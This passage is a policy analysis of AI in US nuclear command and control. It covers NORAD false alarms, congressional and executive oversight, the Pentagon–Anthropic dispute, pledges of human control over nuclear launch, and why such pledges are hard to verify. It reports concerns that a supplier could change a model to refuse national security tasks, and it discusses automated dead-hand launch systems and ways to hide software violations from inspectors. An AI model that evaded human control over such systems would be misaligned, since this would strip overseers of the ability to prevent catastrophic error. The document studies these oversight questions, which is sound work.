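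Brown also told Carter that engineers had changed the software after June 3 to recognize a repeat of the error. The new software did not immediately identify a similar error on June 6. The public Senate report mentions neither the May incident nor the failed correction. The classified version may have covered both.

These omissions matter because they concern how well the organization learned from its mistakes. A six-second fault was an early sign of the fault that sent bomber crews to their aircraft six days later. A reader of the public version would think that NORAD first encountered the problem on June 3 and then deliberately reproduced it to find the cause. They would not know that the first software fix had been inadequate.

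### What Congress may learn less often

Every two years, the executive branch reports to Congress on its plans for nuclear warheads, delivery systems, production sites and command and control. Section 1633 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would change this to every four years, starting in 2027, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The report after the 2027 one would then come in 2031 instead of 2029.

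Four years between reports is a long time for software, though it may be reasonable for a submarine program that lasts decades. For example, the Pentagon began working with Anthropic in 2024 and ordered staff to remove the company's products in March 2026, all of which could have happened between two reports.

Congress is giving up only some of its oversight. The same bill would extend reporting rules to informal reviews of nuclear policy, and the committee asked for a briefing on protecting nuclear systems from cyberattacks and drones. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* describes how the previous year's act changed the law on the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials who coordinate work on the arsenal. But regular reports arrive even when nobody suspects a problem, whereas members have to know what to ask for to get a briefing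 or special report.

On October 29, 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin of the Judiciary Committee and Robert Garcia of the Oversight Committee, requested a closed White House briefing by November 11 on President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted to know about contracts with AI companies, security safeguards, past incidents and the records the White House keeps of chatbot prompts and responses. The lawmakers cited press reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

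They also cited the Minab school strike and the misidentification of a ship, which they said could have led to war with China. Their letter treats Minab as a misuse of AI, although the evidence so far points to an outdated target record. Records of what the software did would help settle such disputes.

Raskin and Garcia are in the minority on their committees, so they can ask for a briefing but can't issue a subpoena on their own. They argue that the Presidential Records Act covers the President's exchanges with chatbots. The National Archives advises agencies to keep AI results that officials rely on to make decisions, but each agency judges when officials have relied on them.

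The request exposes a gap in nuclear oversight, even though it was not about nuclear weapons. The yearly cyber assessment and the Failsafe Review cover NC3 and related systems. They would not cover a commercial chatbot that a president consults during a crisis, although the President alone can order a launch.

### Accountability inside the executive branch

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure the systems are reliable and controllable. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law. The public text applies to the whole Pentagon but does not mention nuclear weapons. The President also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, due within 90 days.

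Most of the checks in NSPM-11 rely on the White House. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it within 30 days to two of the President's assistants. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress. Defense and intelligence officials must write standard methods for testing AI and submit them to the White House before publishing any. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a citizen or company could not sue simply because an agency had skipped a test.

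*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer. Nguyen notes that Biden's policy sent advanced models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing, while Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies. He thinks this can work if the agencies build real means of verification, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz sees more continuity than change and considers human accountability the right approach, but he questions whether this administration will respect the institutions meant to check it. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, calling the memorandum's language on constitutional rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing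 Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Accountability within the chain of command gives a commander a reason to ask whether software works. But accountability does little when the commander and staff share a mistaken belief about the software, or when the person who approved it would also have to report its failure.

### What a supplier can see and refuse

NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or substantially change a military AI system without the government's approval. This provision followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose contract terms barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither limit was specifically about nuclear command.

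Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, officials ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

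In the lawsuit that followed, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stated that once the government deploys Claude on a classified system, the company has no access to it, cannot observe how people use it, and cannot enforce its usage policy there. According to the brief, Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, and the government then tests the model itself. Anthropic had a reason to play down its influence, and a Pentagon official listed ways in which he thought the company could still affect a delivered model. But the company's statement that it can't enforce its usage policy is easier to believe, because it presents that policy as a safeguard and gains nothing by admitting this.

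On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform some national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two positions are compatible, since a company can have no control over a model already running on a secret network but considerable influence over its replacement.

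The judges could settle this without examining what the military had done with Claude. In April they had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case went on, because they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In August a judge in California had ruled against a second Pentagon designation, made under a different law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing in Washington, and the case was still open in November.

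One episode suggests that suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models, including any that help with missile warning. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, about the model's role in the January operation to capture Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The Pentagon cited the episode as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

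Judge Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had said at a hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice by the company. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat itself. The Pentagon answers that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to use weapons, and that a company should not have a veto. Even people who accept that answer need another overseer, because suppliers can't check how the military uses the model after delivery.

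### Do errors need an outside audience?

Critics of secrecy argue that it lets organizations grow used to their own mistakes. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, who said after the false alarm of 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater found evidence to support his complaint. Until June 1980, nobody had kept records of false messages caused by computer and communications faults, although NORAD spokesmen thought they might occur two or three times a year. Without records, even people with every clearance could not tell whether the problem was getting worse.

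Secrecy also limits the number of experts who can look for a flaw. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing it. Three reviewers would have a 49 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.8³), and twenty would have a 99 percent chance. Clearing more experts is slow. Vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret clearances took 18 months, and a model can become obsolete in that time.

Defenders of classified review can point to the same inquiry, in which cleared specialists found the faulty chip. Air Force staff checked more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires. Four groups, including Texas Instruments and a private laboratory in Colorado, separately examined whether tarnish on the chip had caused the fault, and all ruled it out. Publishing the wiring diagrams would probably not have led to the answer sooner and could have helped a saboteur. Cleared reviewers of AI could likewise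 test a warning program on real satellite data that outsiders will never see.

The 1980 case supports the defenders' argument about finding a technical cause. It gives less support to their argument about judging whether an organization has fixed its habits, because the officials who run a program can shelve a secret report that criticizes them. Publication made the senators' criticism of management and purchasing harder to ignore, and it did little harm because most of that criticism did not depend on secret data.

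### Three proposals

Most of the effort in independent testing by people with security clearances would go into getting them access. They would need real warning data, working crews and the right to report to congressional committees without approval from the office that bought the software. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range and standard test methods, but it leaves both to agencies that are under orders to adopt AI quickly. The Failsafe Review is a better precedent because Congress required it to be independent. To involve more experts, the testers could give researchers without clearances a similar model trained on invented data, though those researchers would miss flaws that appear only with real data.

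If categories of AI use were reported publicly, outsiders would know which tasks the software performs, such as finding sensor faults or drafting options, and whether a person checks the result. The reports could also include totals, like the conference counts of 1980. An annual table might show that a program flagged 2,000 readings, crews rejected 150 of the flags as wrong, and three went to senior officers. An opponent would learn little from those totals, but Congress and the public could see a sudden rise. The House Armed Services Committee's bill includes a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could collect the underlying data.

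Officials could easily manipulate a list of categories. If they do not count older rule-based programs as AI, a heavily automated system could appear to contain no AI. Outsiders could not detect this, but GAO or a committee with access to the classified list could compare it with the public one. Publication and cleared review would therefore work better together than either would alone.

A formal risk assessment would set the tests that software must go through before it enters nuclear command. Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposes three kinds:

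- Testers would measure how often a model invents false information, using data close to what it would meet in service.
- They would watch operators use the software when tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they trust it too much.
- They would attack the system to find out how the software and its users respond, for example by planting misleading data.

The second test is the most valuable addition, because a program can perform well in a laboratory and still mislead a tired crew. But under the memo's plan, Strategic Command would help write the framework and run the assessments, and would then use the software. The Pentagon's AI office would share the work, and both it and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would join the Nuclear Weapons Council. All of these bodies belong to the executive branch, and people who need a system for their mission should not be the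 only ones to judge whether it works.

The framework could be public even if the results were secret. Experts without security clearances could then point out a missing test, such as whether crews can still recognize a real attack after the software has given several false warnings. But a framework limited to NC3 and warhead work would miss an intelligence summary written by an ordinary language model, or a president's conversation with a commercial chatbot. To cover those, Congress would have to define the review's scope by the decisions AI can influence rather than the network it runs on.

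## What have governments promised about human control, and can rivals verify it?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly declared that people will keep control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. Rivals have no reliable way to check these pledges. Some pledges cover everything that informs or carries out a launch decision, while others cover only the decision itself.

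In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body the US Congress set up, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association has collected the statements governments have made since.

| Date | Who | Main wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control in general |
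| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Informing and executing |
| October 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for the same actions, when the President decides to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use | Informing and executing |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
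| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defense act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Executing |
| 2025 | Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| November 2025 | China | Humans must "take the ultimate responsibility", with all relevant weapons under human control | Responsibility and control in general |
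| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Control in general |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the President's decisions | Informing and executing |

The Russian wording comes from a machine translation, so it can't support fine distinctions.

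The United States, Britain and France made their joint pledge in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The Blueprint for Action, issued at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, repeats it almost word for word. All three governments endorsed the Blueprint. Pakistan did too, so it has accepted both the broad and the narrow wording.

The American pledge changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The 2022 version required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 version drops that phrase and adds "in all cases". The change could strengthen the pledge, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it not critical, or weaken it, because one person anywhere in the flow of information might now be enough to satisfy it.

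### What turns on "informing and executing"

In Blair's timeline of a US launch, which spans half an hour, the President's decision takes only a few minutes. Sensors, warning teams and briefers inform the decision, and officers and crews then carry it out. A government that promises human control over only the decision could still automate all the steps before and after it.

Biden and Xi chose the narrow version of the promise. The United States had already promised more on its own, so the joint statement mattered mainly because China joined it. Three hypothetical systems show how much the wording affects what a government may do.

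The first is a program that filters warning data. Suppose satellites record 10,000 bursts of heat a day, and the program discards all but ten as fires, gas flares or reflections. A leader who sees only those ten still makes the decision, so the program complies with the Biden-Xi wording. Under the 2022 joint paper, discarding a signal is arguably an action critical to informing the decision, so a person should be involved.

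The joint paper does not say how. If an analyst spent one minute on each signal, checking all 10,000 would take about 167 hours of work a day, or seven people on duty around the clock. Checking a random 1 percent would take less than two hours and give a fair idea of how often the program makes mistakes, but it would have only a 1 percent chance of finding a single real missile that the program had wrongly discarded. The United States already uses automatic thresholds in missile warning, so it presumably doesn't mean that a person must look at every signal. It may mean only that people set the thresholds and can inspect the original data.

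The second system ranks 30 possible nuclear strikes and shows the top three to the president, who again makes the decision. Under the broader wording, somebody should control the ranking too. A planner who studied all 30 options and could reorder them would meet that requirement. If the planner only forwarded the list, a government could still describe that person as a human in the loop, but the planner would not control the ranking in any useful sense.

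The third is a dead hand that a leader switches on during a crisis. If it later detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership, it launches without further human action. Its owner could claim that a human made the decision by switching it on. American presidents treated their advance orders to commanders in a similar way.

The word "executing" makes that defense much harder to make, because nobody takes part in carrying out the launch. Section 1638 is even clearer, because a "positive" action means that a person has to do something for the launch to proceed, so failing to stop the machine would not count. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, would pass this test because duty officers had to launch the command rockets.

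| Wording | Filter for warning data | Ranking of strike options | Dead hand switched on by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over "informing and executing" | Needs human involvement, of an unstated kind | Needs human involvement, of an unstated kind | Not allowed, unless people carry out the launch |
| Human control over "the decision" | Allowed | Allowed | Open to dispute |
| "Positive human actions in execution" | Not covered | Not covered | Not allowed, unless people carry out the launch |
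| Humans bear "ultimate responsibility" | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed on responsibility alone |

China's statement also requires human control of the weapons themselves, which seems inconsistent with a dead hand. Russia's phrase "decisive role" could fit almost any arrangement in which a leader turns the system on.

### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and promising to keep them under human control would come close to admitting that it does. The lack of a pledge is therefore poor evidence about Israel's use of AI.

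North Korea, by contrast, has published a law that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law, adopted in September 2022, also gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear weapons. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow a standing order, not that a machine would launch the weapons. Either way, the law has the same purpose as a dead hand, which is to convince enemies that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation.

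### The proposed American ban

Section 1638 is only a statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise human action. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Three Democrats and a Republican had sought such a ban in 2023.

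Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the provision a little differently, saying the draft essentially bans AI from launching nuclear weapons or applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that condition applied to nuclear launch too, the Pentagon could argue that a supervised automatic launch was legal. Liang calls the nuclear ban categorical, and a categorical ban would rule out that argument.

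Even a categorical ban would be narrow. The warning filter and the program that ranks strikes would remain legal, because neither makes the decision to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill on June 2 that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out. Whether a ban on AI launch decisions covers the dead hand would be open to dispute, since its defenders would say the person who switched it on made the decision.

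The ban could also affect AI suppliers. If Congress made it unlawful for AI to decide on a nuclear launch, a contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model would not require the supplier to permit that use.

Under the House committee's version, the Pentagon would have to update its own rules but would have more discretion over their content. The House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on that bill and the Senate committee's draft. The announcement does not mention AI or nuclear launch. Both chambers still had to pass the text and the President had to sign it, so the launch ban was at most a proposal on that date.

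### Rewriting Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, sets the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, ordered another update (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). As far as public sources show, the Pentagon had not issued it by early December.

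The Senate committee's draft would put much of the directive into law and specify what human judgment requires. An operator would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and switch to manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets and give the operator enough data to monitor it.

The draft also makes the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for testing whether the controls work. The administration wanted to cut that office's budget by two thirds, according to Liang. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports.

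Critics disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them, although "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal, considers turning the directive into law necessary but not sufficient. He wants more specific rules so that human oversight is "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

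The directive's scope limits its application to nuclear command more than its definitions do. It governs weapon systems, and a program that filters satellite data or summarizes intelligence is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The new version could be very strict about drones and still not apply to the first two hypothetical systems.

A framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI barred US national security agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. That rule may no longer be in force. Nguyen and Horowitz note that NSPM-11 revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent rule, and outsiders can't tell whether the classified annex does. The US pledge of May 2026 uses similar words, but it is a statement to other governments, not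 an order to American agencies.

### Action at the United Nations

The General Assembly has addressed military AI in several resolutions. Pakistan made the statement in response to one of them, Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, and also urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse human control.

Russia's reply shows why it is difficult to agree on a common text. Moscow called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, since the three hypothetical systems show that one phrase can cover very different systems. It also suits a government that wants to avoid outside limits.

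In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution specifically on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Like most of the Assembly's resolutions, it is not legally binding, so nuclear-armed states don't have to change anything, though it can show them what other countries want.

Many governments support action on autonomous weapons in general. In one UN General Assembly vote, 163 states backed a resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to keep negotiating, but opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The governments left open whether any future rules would be binding.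 A treaty on autonomous weapons might cover a dead hand, but probably not a program that only advises.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The treaty relied on missiles being large, expensive and slow to build. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and inspectors could count the warheads on a missile.

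Software has none of these features. A technician can copy it in seconds, remove it before an inspection and put it back afterwards. The same server can run a maintenance program one day and a launch program the next without looking any different.

A serious violation can also be much smaller with software than with warheads. A country would gain almost nothing by putting extra warheads on one missile, so it would have to cheat on many. If it cheated on 100 out of 700 missiles, inspectors who examined 18 at random would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one violation. With software, one forbidden connection is enough. If a country hid an automatic launch link in one of 250 command systems, about the number that the United States is thought to have, inspectors who examined 18 at random would have only a 7 percent chance of picking the right one, and they would still have to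 recognize the link.

Cryptography can solve a small part of the problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character produces a different hash. If two countries agreed on an approved program, inspectors could compare its hash with that of the program on a particular machine. A match would show that the files were identical, provided the machine reported the correct hash, but another machine might still be able to send the same order.

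Access to the full program would reveal more, including flaws that an enemy could exploit to block a launch. Even that might not be enough to verify human control. An engineer can read a fixed rule such as "alert the duty officer if two sensors agree", but nobody can reliably predict from a machine-learning model's internal numbers what it will do in a situation its testers never tried.

Human procedures are also difficult to verify. A visitor who confirms that a command post has two keys and a rule that two officers must agree still can't tell whether those officers would question a computer's warning. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, might keep them from doing so. Officers will also probably be more careful than usual when they know that foreigners are watching.

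A country could hide a violation for years, as Washington hid its advance orders and Moscow hid Perimeter. People and documents, rather than satellites, eventually revealed both arrangements.

### Partial measures

Governments could make their pledges of human control more specific and somewhat easier to check, but they can't verify human control the way they counted missiles. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards.

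Agreeing on definitions would be the easiest first step, and it would reveal no secrets. Russia has objected to vague terms, so the definitions could describe tasks instead. For example, governments could promise that no launch order will leave a command post unless two people have acted after the warning arrived. This promise would rule out a fully automatic dead hand, no matter who switched it on. It would also give whistleblowers and foreign intelligence agencies a specific violation to look for. But a precise rule makes clear what governments may still do, so negotiators would have to cover warning and planning separately.

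Experts could also compare how they test AI without revealing the results. They might discuss how to measure whether tired crews trust software too much, or how to keep training data out of a live warning system. The United States will have material to offer because the previous year's defense act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A country could describe tests it never carries out. Even so, a rival that adopted a good test would be less likely to start a war by mistake, which benefits everyone its missiles could reach. The main drawback is that better testing also makes the rival's weapons work better.

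Notifications would be most useful after something had gone wrong. Suppose a faulty program in country A reports an attack, and A sends bombers into the air before its officers find the error. Country B sees the bombers but doesn't know why they took off. A could then send B a message explaining the fault and saying when the bombers will land, and B could partly check the message on radar. Notifying a rival about new software is less useful, because the rival can't confirm what the software does and the announcement might alarm it. Either kind of message could be a lie, so B would be unwise to lower its guard until the bombers had landed.

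In a limited demonstration, A could invite officers from B to watch a crew respond to a simulated attack. If the visitors chose when the false warning appeared, A would find it harder to rehearse the result. They would learn that the crew could override the computer and that its procedures required people to act, but not whether the real command post worked the same way. A would also reveal something about how fast its crews respond, so it would probably use a training site and made-up data.

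These measures work better together. Visitors can use a definition to decide what to look for in a demonstration, and both sides can use a shared test to judge the crew's performance. None of these measures would satisfy a government that demands the certainty it had when it counted missiles, and Lin's advice not to rely on limits to a rival's military AI still applies.

### The case for pledges that nobody can verify

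A pledge can constrain the government that makes it, because officers and lawyers can cite it when someone proposes a system that would break it, and the US Congress can ask for an explanation. Pledges have more effect where courts, legislators and journalists have some independence, so they probably constrain Britain, France, India and the United States more than China, Russia or North Korea.

Most governments also have their own reasons to keep the promise. Leaders rarely want to hand nuclear weapons to a machine that might fire by mistake. The promise can still matter, even if it only commits governments to what they already want to do. A government that believes its rival is automating may feel pressure to do the same, and a public pledge gives it some reason to wait.

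A pledge also makes it harder to use automation as a threat, since a government would have to announce an automated launch system for it to deter anyone. Russia could not easily do that after telling other governments that human judgment plays a decisive role. The pledges are therefore most useful against a dead hand meant to frighten an opponent, and less useful against one meant mainly to ensure retaliation if a government's leaders die.

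### The case that they give false comfort

The pledges cover the last step most fully, which is the one governments are least tempted to automate, while AI is spreading through the earlier steps. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them.

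Strategic Command's statement is consistent with the American pledge, because people may check everything the software produces. But the pledge is so loosely worded that it is hard to say what would violate it. A government could formally meet it by placing an officer at each screen, even if the officer had ten seconds per decision and no other source of information. Tsotniashvili similarly fears that the Senate's draft could preserve "the appearance of human control".

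Legislators and the public are probably the most likely to take false comfort from promises of human control. Military planners' job is to distrust their rivals, and they seldom base war plans on promises they can't check. But a legislator who hears that a human will always be in the loop may conclude that the problem is solved and stop asking about warning filters, target lists and intelligence summaries. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for robust safeguards in the 2027 defense act, but a ban that covers only the launch decision could also falsely reassure people.

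The objection is much stronger for warning and planning than for launch. A promise that a person must act before any weapon fires rules out a specific kind of machine, and a government could break it only deliberately. But a promise of human control over the information that reaches a president is too vague to rule anything out until governments say who must check what, how long those people will have, and what they can see besides the software's answer.
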